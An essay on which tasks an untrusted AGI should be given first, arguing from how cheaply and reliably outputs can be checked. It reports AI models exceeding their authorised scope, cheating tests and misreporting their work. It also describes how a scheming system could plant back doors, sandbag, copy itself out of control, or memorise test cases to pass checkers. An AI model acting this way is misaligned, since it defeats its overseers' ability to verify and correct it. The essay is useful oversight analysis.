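# Checkable outputs as a guide to which tasks an untrusted AGI should get first

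## An AI that can do the work but cannot be trusted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at the level of a human expert. To use such a system, an operator needs it to be capable and needs some reason to believe that it is trying to do the work well. An *untrusted AGI* is a system that is capable but whose aims its operators cannot yet confirm, though those aims may be good.

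One proposal for using a capable but untrusted AI is to start it on tasks whose results people can easily check, such as formal proofs, tested code and reproducible experiments. Strategy advice and conceptual research would come later. Conceptual research here means research that neither experiments nor formal methods can test at the time someone has to judge it. Most of the writing on this idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, because researchers there hope to hand much of their own work to AI. The same reasoning applies to other expert work, though the stakes differ.

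Suppose an operator has four jobs for such a system: proving that an encryption protocol has a certain security property, writing a program to move a hospital's records from an old database to a new one, running an experiment on whether a new training method makes a language model more honest, and advising on whether to release that model. The system could do any of these jobs well, or do it badly in a way that looks fine. Asking the system which jobs it would do honestly doesn't help, because the answer would come from the same untrusted system.

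Developers already face a version of this problem. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and had designed it to handle more complex tasks without human help. In internal tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, at times misreporting what it had and had not done.

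That predecessor had come out less than four weeks earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. A clean result for one model evidently gave OpenAI little assurance about the next. But none of this shows that GPT-6.1 Astra had a hidden aim. A model whose training has pushed it towards finishing tasks by any means could leave much the same record as a model with a plan of its own, and an operator who sees only the record may not be able to tell them apart.

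### Error, gaming and scheming

The simplest kind of bad work is honest error, where the system attempts the task its operator set but gets it wrong. These errors may not resemble human ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the hypothetical example of a research agent that writes a test for hidden aims and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The file name alone could tip off the model under test. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

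A *checker* is anything that accepts or rejects an output, such as a program, a test suite, a repeated experiment, a human reviewer or another AI. An AI games a checker when it gets an output accepted without doing what the checker is meant to verify. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists two forms of gaming in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). One is reward hacking, in which the AI cheats directly, for instance by bypassing the tests its program should pass. The other is sycophancy, in which it produces whatever suits the biases of the people judging its output.

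Current models cheat or misreport their work often enough for developers to publish rates. Bowkis and colleagues report, from the developers' own documents, that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. Both models date from the spring of 2026, and neither figure measures how often this happens in ordinary work, since an impossible task leaves no honest way to succeed. But in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes milder misreporting in his own everyday use. He writes that AIs oversell what they have done, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Later models still misreport their work. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's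 *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models OpenAI released in November 2026 were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

*Scheming* is the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden aim, including by behaving well while someone is watching. Under the definition that Bowkis and colleagues use, a model can cheat on a test without scheming, since it may have no plan beyond its score. A schemer is harder to catch because it can choose where to put the bad work. It might write ninety-nine excellent programs and put a back door in the hundredth, where reviewers are least likely to notice it. It might also deliberately hand over mediocre research when it could do better, which is called *sandbagging*, or act outside the task, for example by copying itself out of its operator's control.

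A check on an untrusted AGI's output must withstand deliberate sabotage. If the operator could rule out bad intent, a check against error would be enough. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager who reviews an employee's code. The review may catch innocent bugs but miss bugs the employee is trying to hide, which is fine as long as the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding any. The operator of an untrusted AGI has no such reason, by definition. A check that stops everything a saboteur could submit also stops bad outputs produced by accident or to please a reviewer, because an equally able saboteur could have chosen any of them on purpose.

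Checking covers only the output, though. Checking a proof cannot show whether the system withheld a better theorem, or stop it from copying itself elsewhere during the review. If the system withholds its best work, known as sandbagging, the operator loses some of the benefit, but the accepted work is still sound. Operators need containment and monitoring to deal with actions outside the task. The choice of task can make containment and monitoring easier but cannot replace them.

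### Judging the output and judging where it came from

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to judge a piece of work. *Output-focused* evaluation means examining the work itself, and *process-focused* evaluation means examining whatever produced it. In his example, a reader of a string theory textbook can try to follow its claims, or can ask about the authors' reputation and the peer review behind the book. Most judgements mix the two, which is easy to overlook.

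His best illustration is an alibi. Bob tells the police a detailed and coherent story about the night of the murder, and the investigator believes him, partly because the story is coherent and partly because she doubts that Bob could invent one that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent one that good, so the same story would be much weaker evidence.

Odds make the dependence plain. The odds that the alibi is true, after the interview, are the odds before it multiplied by

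P(such a story | alibi true) / P(such a story | alibi false).

Suppose a truthful man would tell a story this good 80% of the time and an ordinary liar 10% of the time. The story is then 8 times as likely to come from a truthful man as from a liar, so an investigator who started at even odds ends up about 89% sure of the alibi. If the liar is as good at telling stories as the truthful man, both figures are 80%, and the investigator learns nothing from the interview and stays at even odds. This doesn't require superintelligence, since a clever human consultant can already write a persuasive case for a bad strategy.

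Carlsmith points out that a researcher often has good background evidence that a colleague is mostly trying to produce good research, and that this kind of evidence about process may be harder to get for an AI. He sees two main ways to get it. One is to study behaviour. For example, researchers could train a system on physics problems of difficulty 1, test it at difficulty 2, where people can still mark the answers, and use the result to estimate how well it will do at difficulty 3, where they can't. The other is transparency, meaning tools for reading a system's thoughts and motives from the inside.

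Both are worth having, but a scheming system could distort the evidence from either, by doing well on exactly the problems that people can mark or perhaps, if it is able enough, by manipulating its own internal states. Mowshowitz also quotes an early sign of a related difficulty, OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more evaluation awareness (signs of recognising that it was in a test) than GPT-6 Astra. Such awareness doesn't prove bad intent, but it weakens the inference from good behaviour in tests to good behaviour elsewhere, and most process evidence about AI systems currently rests on that inference.

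When an AI can't be trusted, we therefore have to rely more on evaluating its output. Carlsmith reaches the same view about the worst case, getting top-level research out of scheming AIs. He finds that prospect "quite scary" and thinks it probably requires strong output-focused evaluation in particular. But the alibi example also shows that examining the output closely is not enough. The investigator did examine the output, but the value of what she saw still depended on Bob. She would have done better with a check whose result didn't depend on his skill as a storyteller, such as a record from a camera he could not have touched. For a proof, the equivalent is a program that tests whether each step follows from the ones before it, whoever wrote them.

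### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Only some tasks allow a check of that sort. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a scale from a 2024 essay by Jan Leike, who has led alignment work at OpenAI. The scale runs from *crisp tasks*, which have clear criteria for success and on which experts reliably agree, to *fuzzy tasks*, where it is hard to specify what makes an output good and reasonable experts may disagree.

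Fuzziness alone does little harm. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is a fuzzy task because nobody can write down exactly what makes the answer right, but almost anyone can judge the answer. The dangerous cases are what the paper calls *hard-to-supervise* tasks, which are fuzzy tasks where human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. This often happens where people can't quickly find out that they were wrong.

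The operator's four jobs fall at different points on this scale:

- The proof is crisp. Proving a mathematical result is one of the paper's own examples, although someone still has to decide whether the property in the theorem is the one that matters for the protocol.
- The database program is fairly crisp. Writing code for an experiment is the paper's other example, and here a test can compare the records before and after the move. What the tests leave out remains a matter of judgement.
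- The experiment straddles the scale. Another team can run it again and see whether the numbers come out the same. Whether a score on an honesty test says much about honesty is a fuzzy question, and rerunning the experiment will not answer it.
- The release advice is fuzzy, and very likely hard to supervise as well.

Carlsmith notes that a business strategy eventually produces a clear result, since it either makes money or doesn't. But the result can take years, and there are few such results to learn from. For advice on releasing a dangerous model, the result might also come too late to be useful.

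A task's place on the scale is less exact than the list suggests. Bowkis and colleagues warn that work which appears crisp is often full of small judgement calls. Their example is automated red teaming, in which an AI attacks a model to find its faults. This requires decisions about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. Each decision is minor, but together they affect whether the experiment is valid. An operator who classifies "run the experiment" as a crisp task has probably handed over some fuzzy tasks with it.

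### Where the idea of an order came from

The ordering idea grew out of a plan to have AI do alignment research. Leike (2022), in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, proposed that people could aim to build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors, rather than solve the whole alignment problem themselves. He argued that the system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things in parallel, and because "evaluation is often easier than generation". He found it much easier to recognize a promising alignment idea than to come up with one, so a model might offer a hundred ideas, or a million, and people could keep the best.

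Leike's proposal contains much of the later one, but not its order of tasks. He suggested starting with writing code because AI had recently made a lot of progress at it, so he chose by ability rather than by how easily the output could be checked. He also assumed the system was "sufficiently aligned", which the operator of an untrusted AGI cannot assume.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike asked which tasks researchers could offload to AI systems, and "in which order". He separated ordinary machine learning work, such as implementing and running experiments, from the more open questions particular to alignment, such as which experiments to run at all. He expected the wider field to automate the first kind and wanted his own team to work on the second. By then he was also asking whether a system that did most of the research would lie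 to the people in charge, since it would be doing far more than they could look at.

In April 2025, Carlsmith proposed deciding which alignment research to automate first by how easily the results can be evaluated. AIs would start with research that experiments or formal methods can test, and the results would then help with the remaining conceptual work. This is the closest version of the idea to the proposal here. He developed it mainly for systems that are not scheming, then returned to the possibility of scheming.

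Since then, the debate has largely been about how much of the work can be checked. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin suggests that a task may be fuzzy partly because there is no safe way to learn from outcomes. A team can train a more powerful model and measure its abilities, but it cannot safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance. Bowkis and colleagues criticise a plan in which people confirm that their first research agents are not scheming, assign them empirical work, and base the safety case for each new generation on the results of the last. They argue that this could produce a convincing but badly mistaken verdict of safety even if no agent ever schemes, because someone still has to judge what the experiments show as a whole.

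## What makes an output cheap to check

An operator who calls an output "cheap to check" could mean several things, and an output can have some of them without the others. With an untrusted AGI, five conditions have to hold together:

1. A specification exists, meaning an exact statement of what the output must satisfy.
2. The check costs little next to producing the output.
3. The checker's *miss rate*, the probability that a bad output passes, stays low even when the producer is trying to get bad work through.
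4. Running the check is safe.
5. The specification covers what the user cares about.

A new logo for the hospital is hard to check because nobody has specified what would make it right, even though anyone can look at it in seconds and looking does no harm. Two sensible reviewers can disagree without either being mistaken. Strictly speaking, the miss rate is also undefined, because nothing settles which logos are bad.

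The result of a month-long computer simulation may be too expensive to check, even though its specification is exact (the number this program gives on this input). A second run on a trusted machine would expose a false report, but it would take another month. Whether a check is too expensive depends on what the operator would otherwise pay for trustworthy work. An AGI's own labour may cost almost nothing, and a check that costs much more than that can still be worth buying.

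A checker's miss rate depends on who submits the work. Suppose a sorting program is tested on twenty fixed lists that the AGI has already seen. If a programmer had made an honest mistake, the program would probably fail on at least one of the lists, so the test's miss rate would be low. A producer who only wanted to pass could store the twenty right answers and return nonsense for every other list, which would make the miss rate 100%.

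Some checks are dangerous to run. If the operator can test a program only by giving it full internet access, a one-second run might show whether it does its job, but a malicious program may also do harm in that second.

Finally, suppose the specification for the hospital's new database requires only that every record match the old one. A program could meet that requirement and still let anyone on the staff read every record. Even tests that were quick, harmless and impossible to fool would miss this, because the specification doesn't say who may read what. The failure is easy to overlook, since the program passes every test. It also limits how much of the job the operator can hand over. If the AGI writes the specification as well as the program, someone has to check the specification too, because it also comes from an untrusted system.

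### Verifier's law and the price of checking

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), gives a similar list for a different purpose. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Training by trial and error needs a score for every attempt, so people can train an AI on any task they can score. Wei counts a task as verifiable when everyone agrees what good solutions are, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions are easy to rank by quality.

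Much of Wei's list carries over to checking an untrusted AGI's work. Agreement about good solutions serves as a specification, and speed and scale both affect how much effort a check takes. Ranking matters less to an operator who only has to accept or reject a proof. Wei's list omits whether a check is safe to run, which is reasonable for sudoku and competition maths. The larger difference is that a check with some errors can be good enough for training if it tracks quality closely across a system's usual attempts, whereas an operator who may be dealing with a saboteur has to worry about the worst output that could pass.

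Developers can also use answer keys in training. Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes marking a competition answer quick, and a thorough set of test cases lets someone check code without reading it. A blog post, *rethinking verifiability*, separates problems that people can check as given, such as a coding task that includes its own tests, from problems that they can check only with privileged information, such as the true answer. Both kinds are useful for training. But an operator mostly wants an AGI for answers that nobody has yet, and those have no key. A system could therefore train on thousands of marked problems and then be given one whose answer nobody can check.

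If verifier's law is roughly right, it supports starting with checkable tasks, since AI systems should be strongest at those. The evidence for it is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Wei observes that AI systems have solved most popular benchmarks and that nearly all of these are easy to verify, but he also says that a benchmark without the properties that make verification easy would struggle to become popular. Progress on tasks that nobody could measure would have been hard to see. The law would also be a reason for caution, because a system that became good at a task by passing checks has had a lot of practice at passing them, which isn't quite the same skill as doing the task.

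Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put a price on checking. In their model, the cost for a human to verify task *i* is

c(i) = w × t(i) / S

where w is an expert's wage, t(i) is the feedback delay (how long it takes for the truth about the output to come out) and S is the expert's experience, which lets her foresee some of the truth without waiting. The whole delay counts, even if reading the output takes an hour, because someone carries the risk of an undiscovered error all that time. People can afford to verify a task if c(i) is below a budget B, the most they would pay to be sure of the result.

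Suppose an expert earns $200 an hour and has enough experience to cut the delay to a tenth. Verification then costs $2 for a test suite that runs for six minutes and about $350,000 for a business strategy that takes two years to show results. Hiring a more experienced expert may not lower the cost, because wages can rise faster than skill. If wages grow as S^1.5, someone with four times the experience checks four times as fast but earns eight times as much, so the check costs twice as much.

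Catalini and colleagues then sort tasks into four zones by the cost of automating them and the cost of verifying them. Work that is cheap to automate and cheap to verify is in the "Safe Industrial Zone". Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify is in the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms have a reason to use the output unchecked. The other two zones contain work that machines can't yet do cheaply, whether or not people can verify it. In the model, those two zones empty as computing power grows without limit. So for a system that can do most intellectual work, the cost of verification alone determines which zone a task is in.

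Catalini and colleagues depart from the five conditions on one point, arguing that a task can be safe to automate without a full specification as long as people can verify the outcome. That seems right for a lot of ordinary work, such as spotting the bus in a photograph. But the looser the standard, the more the check depends on the checker's impression, which a capable AI can influence.

The formula also assigns each task a fixed delay before a failure is discovered, but a saboteur can partly choose that delay. The hospital's new program could pass its six-minute tests and still contain a back door that nobody notices until someone uses it three years later.

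Using AI to check AI lowers the cost of checking, and in the model many more tasks then seem affordable to check. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence. If the checker tends to miss the same errors as the producer, the share of work that appears verified can stay the same while its actual quality falls. Existing AI checkers give some reason for this worry. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checker errors, reports that language models acting as judges tend to accept too much, and that wrong acceptances rise sharply when someone tries to fool them, sometimes with an answer that is just a single symbol. Several of the judges in those tests were older models, and some types of checker performed much better.

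### Is checking easier than doing?

Much of the optimism about delegating work to AI rests on the slogan "verification is easier than generation". Leike used a version of it in his case for automating alignment research. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth associates it with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks checking solutions is easy in some general sense, which would imply that delegation is generally workable too.

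The slogan owes some of its appeal to computer science. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An example is whether a large sudoku grid has a solution. Finding one may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a completed grid by going through its rows, columns and boxes. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have quick checks but no quick solutions, but nobody has proved it.

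In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture that P ≠ NP supports only the much narrower claim that checking is easier than solving for those problems. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. Writing one is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do, but no method can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

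One commenter on the post replies that an operator doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. Suppose she asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the rules of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. She can send it back and ask for another. The same commenter gives the example of asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.000001 inches tall, the operator doesn't need a better ruler, because she can ask for a taller pile. Another commenter says the producer should supply a proof that the program halts. The operator can then reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow.

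The next objection in the thread is that asking again does little against an adversary, who will look for an output that fools both the checker and the person using it. Outputs that are obviously hard to check get sent back, so the dangerous ones are those that look easy to check and pass. The defender of the slogan answers that hidden flaws are usually easy to confirm once someone points them out, so other AI systems could help find them. He cites a contest for writing innocent-looking C programs that misbehave, where he found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once they were explained. His opponent replies that people would rarely notice the flaws that are hardest to recognise, so not having seen any proves little. At least in software, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by exploiting it.

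Wentworth is right that checking isn't generally easier than doing, but the operator doesn't need it to be, because she chooses which tasks to set and which outputs to accept. She does lose every good output she can't recognise as good. For some tasks this may be all of them. However often she asks for release advice, for example, she won't get any that she can verify from the advice alone. She also has to notice when an output is too hard to check, and a deceptive AGI will try to prevent that.

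A mathematical version of the slogan does hold generally. As one commenter explains, checking an answer never has to take more effort than finding it, provided the checker may choose what counts as evidence, because the checker could ignore the evidence and solve the problem from scratch. This doesn't help much if only the untrusted system can solve the problem. A check can also take a long time even when it is easier than the work. If checking a ten-year project takes a tenth of the effort, it still takes a year.

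### Answers that need a certificate

Two answers to the same question can differ greatly in how easy they are to check. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, which describes checkers that AI agents built for the answers of automated solvers, gives an example small enough to work by hand. It has two variables, x and y, each either true or false, and four clauses that must all be true at once:

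1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Without clause 4, setting both x and y to true solves the problem, and anyone can confirm this by reading down the list. With clause 4 there is no solution, so a solver that reports "unsatisfiable" has no assignment to offer as evidence. The bare answer looks the same whether the solver is right, mistaken or lying.

A *certificate* is extra evidence that makes such an answer checkable. Here it consists of two more lines, each with a list of the earlier lines that justify it:

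- Line 5 is the clause "x", from lines 1 and 2. Suppose x were false. Then line 1 would force y to be true, which would make line 2 false. So x must be true.
- Line 6 is the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, from lines 5, 3 and 4. Line 5 forces x to be true, line 3 then forces y to be true, and that makes line 4 false. The four original clauses therefore contradict one another.

Each line lists what it depends on, in order, so the checker can follow the steps without searching. Trying every combination would be just as quick with two variables, which have only four combinations, but it is impossible in practice with 300. There are 2^300 combinations in that case, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. The producer still has to find a certificate, and it may be very long. Most computer scientists suspect that no system of certificates provides a short one for every problem that has no solution.

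Claims that something is the best possible are hard to check for the same reason. Finding a cheaper plan would refute the claim that a plan is the cheapest, but the plan alone can't show that no cheaper one exists. Philipp notes that many security analyses state their strongest results as negatives, such as that no attack on a protocol exists. If an AGI reports an attack on an operator's encryption protocol, the operator can try it, but she learns very little from a report that the AGI found none unless it also supplies a proof.

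A second system's failure to find a flaw is no substitute for a proof. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using AI agents for research in economic theory, warns that a checker that fails to break a claim has ruled out only the attacks it tried, and that a flawed step would go undetected if both the producer and the checker believed it. Some negative claims have no obvious certificate. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives the example of claiming that a plan contains no hidden harmful message, which can't be shown just by handing over the plan.

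### What repeated attempts do to a checker

Sending work back has a cost that the sand-pile example hides. Every new attempt is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. Take a checker with a miss rate of 1% and a system that cannot do the task but may try 300 times. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one bad output gets through is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

A checker that catches 99% of bad outputs has about a 95% chance of accepting at least one out of 300 independent attempts. A system that learns from its rejections could have an even better chance of getting bad work accepted.

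Most systems can do a task some of the time, so the operator will also want to know how many of the outputs she accepts are bad. Let g be the share of attempts that are good and m the miss rate, and suppose the checker accepts every good output. The share of accepted outputs that are bad is then

(1 − g)m / [(1 − g)m + g].

If a check accepts every good output and 1% of bad ones, and half of all attempts are good, about 1% of accepted outputs are bad (0.005 / 0.505). If only one attempt in 1,000 is good, about 91% of accepted outputs are bad (0.00999 / 0.01099).

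| Share of attempts that are good | Average attempts until one passes (1% miss rate) | Accepted outputs that are bad (1% miss rate) | Accepted outputs that are bad (0.01% miss rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 91% | 9% |

The checker is the same down each column, but its acceptances become less reliable as the task gets harder. Once good attempts are rarer than the bad ones the checker misses, most of what it accepts is bad. A miss rate measured on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust an accepted output on a hard one, even if the miss rate itself stays the same.

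On some tasks, a model produces correct answers only rarely. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers from a model for each of a set of maths problems and found many problems where correct answers appeared, but rarely. Newer models would do better on those problems, but an operator will presumably want to use an AGI on problems at the edge of its ability. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that working quantum programs are so rare among plausible ones that generating many and then selecting from them becomes impractical.

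Limiting the number of attempts only partly helps. With ten tries instead of 300, the system that can't do the task gets a bad output through about 10% of the time. But the limit reduces good and bad outputs in the same proportion, so the percentages in the table don't change. An output that passes on the third try is as likely to be bad as one that passes on the ninetieth. This follows from the general formula in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) for systems that retry until a checker accepts.

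An operator can tell from a long run of failures that a task is hard, unless the system can test its attempts privately against its own copy of the checker and submit only the one that passes. Errors also build up over a long job. If 1% of accepted steps are bad, a job of 100 steps has about a 63% chance of containing at least one bad step.

More checks can lower the miss rate if they fail independently. Two independent checks that each miss 1% of bad outputs together miss only 0.01%, which gives the last column of the table. But if a checker misses 1% of bad outputs because they contain a flaw it can't detect, the same outputs will pass even if it runs twenty times, and a saboteur would try to produce outputs with that flaw.

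*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a rule for how many checks are enough. Suppose a false claim has at most an even chance of surviving each check, regardless of earlier results, and one failure ends the review. Requiring seven passes in a row then keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below 1%, since 2^7 is 128. To keep the total risk below 1% over 300 attempts, the operator needs 15 passes each time, since 300 / 2^15 is about 0.9%. The guarantee holds however the AI adapts its answers, but only if the chance of surviving each check really is at most even. Opening random records after the hospital's move would soon expose a program that had corrupted half of them, but would probably miss one that had altered a single patient's record.

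A *sound* checker never accepts an output that violates the specification. Its miss rate is zero, so every bad-output figure in the table becomes zero too. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) contrasts proof checkers, which it treats as never accepting a wrong answer, with imperfect checkers such as unit tests and AI judges. It finds that the best number of attempts with an imperfect checker is finite and low. With a sound checker, a system can make 300 attempts or 300 million without making the accepted answers any less reliable, though harder problems take more time and computing.

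## The argument for giving checkable tasks first

Even with a good checker, an operator still has to decide which jobs to hand over, and when. The argument for starting with checkable tasks has five premises:

1. The expected harm of a task depends on how often people use bad outputs and how much damage those outputs do.
2. A good check lowers that frequency, whatever the system's motives.
3. Trust is lowest at the start.
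4. Some checkable tasks yield products that make later tasks safer.
5. Waiting for the fuzzy tasks costs less than early undetected errors would.

If all five premises hold, the operator should begin with tasks whose outputs she can check easily and leave the fuzzy ones for later. But some of the premises are weak. One is that a check works whatever the system's motives, which is fully true of very few checkers. The premise about trust needs rewording. The premise about waiting is the weakest, because it depends on events outside the operator's control.

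### What a handed-over task is worth

A simple model shows how much the miss rate matters. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose the AGI makes one attempt, the checker accepts every good output, and the operator throws away whatever the checker rejects. Then

net value = gV − (1 − g)mL − c

where g is the chance that the output is good, V is what a good output is worth, m is the miss rate, L is the loss if the operator uses a bad output, and c is the cost of checking.

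Suppose g = 0.9, V = 10, L = 1,000 and c = 1. Good outputs contribute 9 on average. If m is 0.001, the operator uses a bad output once in 10,000 jobs, for an average loss of 0.1, and the task is worth 7.9 after subtracting 1 for the check. If m is 0.5, she uses a bad output once in 20 jobs, for an average loss of 50, and the task is worth −42. The task breaks even at m = 0.08.

But the operator of an untrusted AGI doesn't know g, so the table varies both g and the miss rate and keeps V, L and c fixed.

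| Chance of a good output (g) | Net value at m = 0.001 | Net value at m = 0.05 | Net value at m = 0.5 | Break-even miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 3 | −42 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | −21 | −246 | 0.008 |

With the strong check, the task is worth doing in every row, and remains so as long as g is above about 18%. With the weak check, it is worth doing only if g is above about 98%. So an operator with a strong check can be badly wrong about the system and still be right to hand over the task. I think this is the best reason to prefer checkable tasks, and it doesn't require any view about the AGI's goals.

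The model treats L as a fixed number, which fits honest errors better than sabotage. A careless system's errors could fall anywhere in the hospital's database, while a saboteur would place its one error where it would do the most damage. L matters whenever the miss rate is above zero, so even the task with the strong check would fall from 7.9 to −2 if sabotage raised L from 1,000 to 100,000.

A task can also risk an irrecoverable loss even when its average value is positive, and an operator could reasonably refuse it for that reason. Carlsmith points out that if an AI's cheating spoils a training run, the team can try again, but if it leads to a critical flaw in a safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use), there may be no second attempt.

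Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a similar choice for a worker who can do a task herself, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. In their illustrative example, the worker alone succeeds 75% of the time and the AI alone 65%. If she caught 80% of the AI's errors, delegating with a check would succeed 86% of the time (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.75), more often than either alone. The operator of an AGI may not be able to redo the task herself, since she may want the AGI for work that no person can do.

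Huang and colleagues also find that a tiny difference in checking ability can change the best choice completely, for example from doing all the work by hand to delegating all of it. The illustration here is similarly sensitive. At g = 0.9, an operator who believes her miss rate is 0.05 thinks the task is worth 3, but if the true rate is 0.1, it is worth −2.

Their other warning is that a worker may rationally skip the check when most of the loss would fall on her employer. Suppose the operator would bear only 50 of the 1,000 loss. The task with the weak check is then worth 5.5 to her, but −42 once everyone's losses count. The same could happen with an AI developer that gains from a release while the public bears most of the risk.

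### Checks, motives and trust

Only a sound checker is guaranteed to catch sabotage as reliably as it catches honest mistakes. Carlsmith notes that people have a fairly strong record of evaluating work in physics and biology, but that they generally haven't faced much active sabotage while doing so. A reviewer's miss rate on human colleagues' work is therefore the wrong number to use in the formula for an untrusted AGI.

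Even without sabotage, work that an AI checker accepts can contain many errors. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tested a workflow in which one AI answers challenging financial questions and another judges the answers. With the judge's confidence threshold at 0.90, 13.46% of the answers that passed in the first round were wrong, as were 24.68% of those that first passed in a later round, after revision. The error rate may have been higher in later rounds because the questions that needed revision were harder.

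These figures are shares of accepted answers, not miss rates, but they are enough to decide when an operator should use the answers. At the first-round rate, using an accepted answer is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about six times as much harm as a right one does good. For answers that passed later, the limit is about three times. In the illustration, a wrong answer does a hundred times as much harm as a right one does good, which is far above both limits.

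Trust in the system isn't necessarily lowest at the start. If good work would make the operator more confident, bad work has to make her less confident, and if her present confidence is reasonable, the possible changes balance out on average. So she can't expect to trust the system more next month, but she can expect to know more about it, which is enough for the argument.

Suppose she thinks the system's g is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.5. A fuzzy task with a miss rate of 0.5 is then worth either 3.9 or −246, for an average of about −121, so she should refuse it. If she could find out which system she had before deciding, she would assign the task only if g were 0.99, and the average would be about 2. Her average trust is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes from waiting to find out. It is harder to say whether checkable work can be used to identify which system she has, because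 a schemer would do that work well too.

Trust may also fall when a developer replaces one system with a more capable one. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that less capable AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming, so it recommends handing safety research and strategy to AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires. If that is right, an operator who gives the first system only proofs and code, and waits for its successor before asking for strategy advice, may be asking the less trustworthy of the two. The premise that trust grows over time is more plausible for a single system than for a series of them, and the operator may need to start again with checkable tasks for each new model.

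### Why the argument gives an order

So far, the argument mostly supports a list of permitted tasks. If the tasks don't affect one another and the operator learns nothing from them along the way, she should assign every task with a positive value, in any convenient order, and withhold the rest. A shortage of people to check the work would still create a queue, and Catalini and colleagues expect human verification capacity to become the main limit on economic growth. But the tasks with the most value per hour of checking would go first, and a task's place in the queue would not change its risk.

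Order affects risk only if trust changes over time or one task alters the risk of another. In the illustration, one task is worth 7.9 and has a strong check, while the other is worth −42 and has a weak check. If the tasks are independent, the operator should do the first and refuse the second. But if the output of the first task cuts the second's miss rate from 0.5 to 0.05, the second task's value rises to 3, and doing both in that order is worth 10.9. Doing them in the opposite order is worth −34.1.

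Carlsmith suggests experiments that could yield such a product. Researchers could write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes, find people who can't spot them, and test whether AI assistance helps. One form of assistance is a debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The share of mistakes that people still overlook is an estimate of the miss rate. An AGI could run many such experiments, and other people could repeat them. However, the estimate would cover only the kinds of mistake that researchers thought to plant, so if the miss rate were 0.05 in the experiment, it might be much higher against a saboteur.

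The idea of using early, safe work to build up to riskier work predates today's language models. Self-Aware Systems' *The Safe AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) compares it to building a stone arch. A half-built arch is unstable, so ancient builders put up a wooden form, laid the stones on top, and removed the wood once the arch could stand. Similarly, developers would build a sequence of provably safe systems, using each to help build a less limited one. Self-Aware Systems' *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015) adds that the early systems would be highly constrained, which makes their safety properties simpler to specify.

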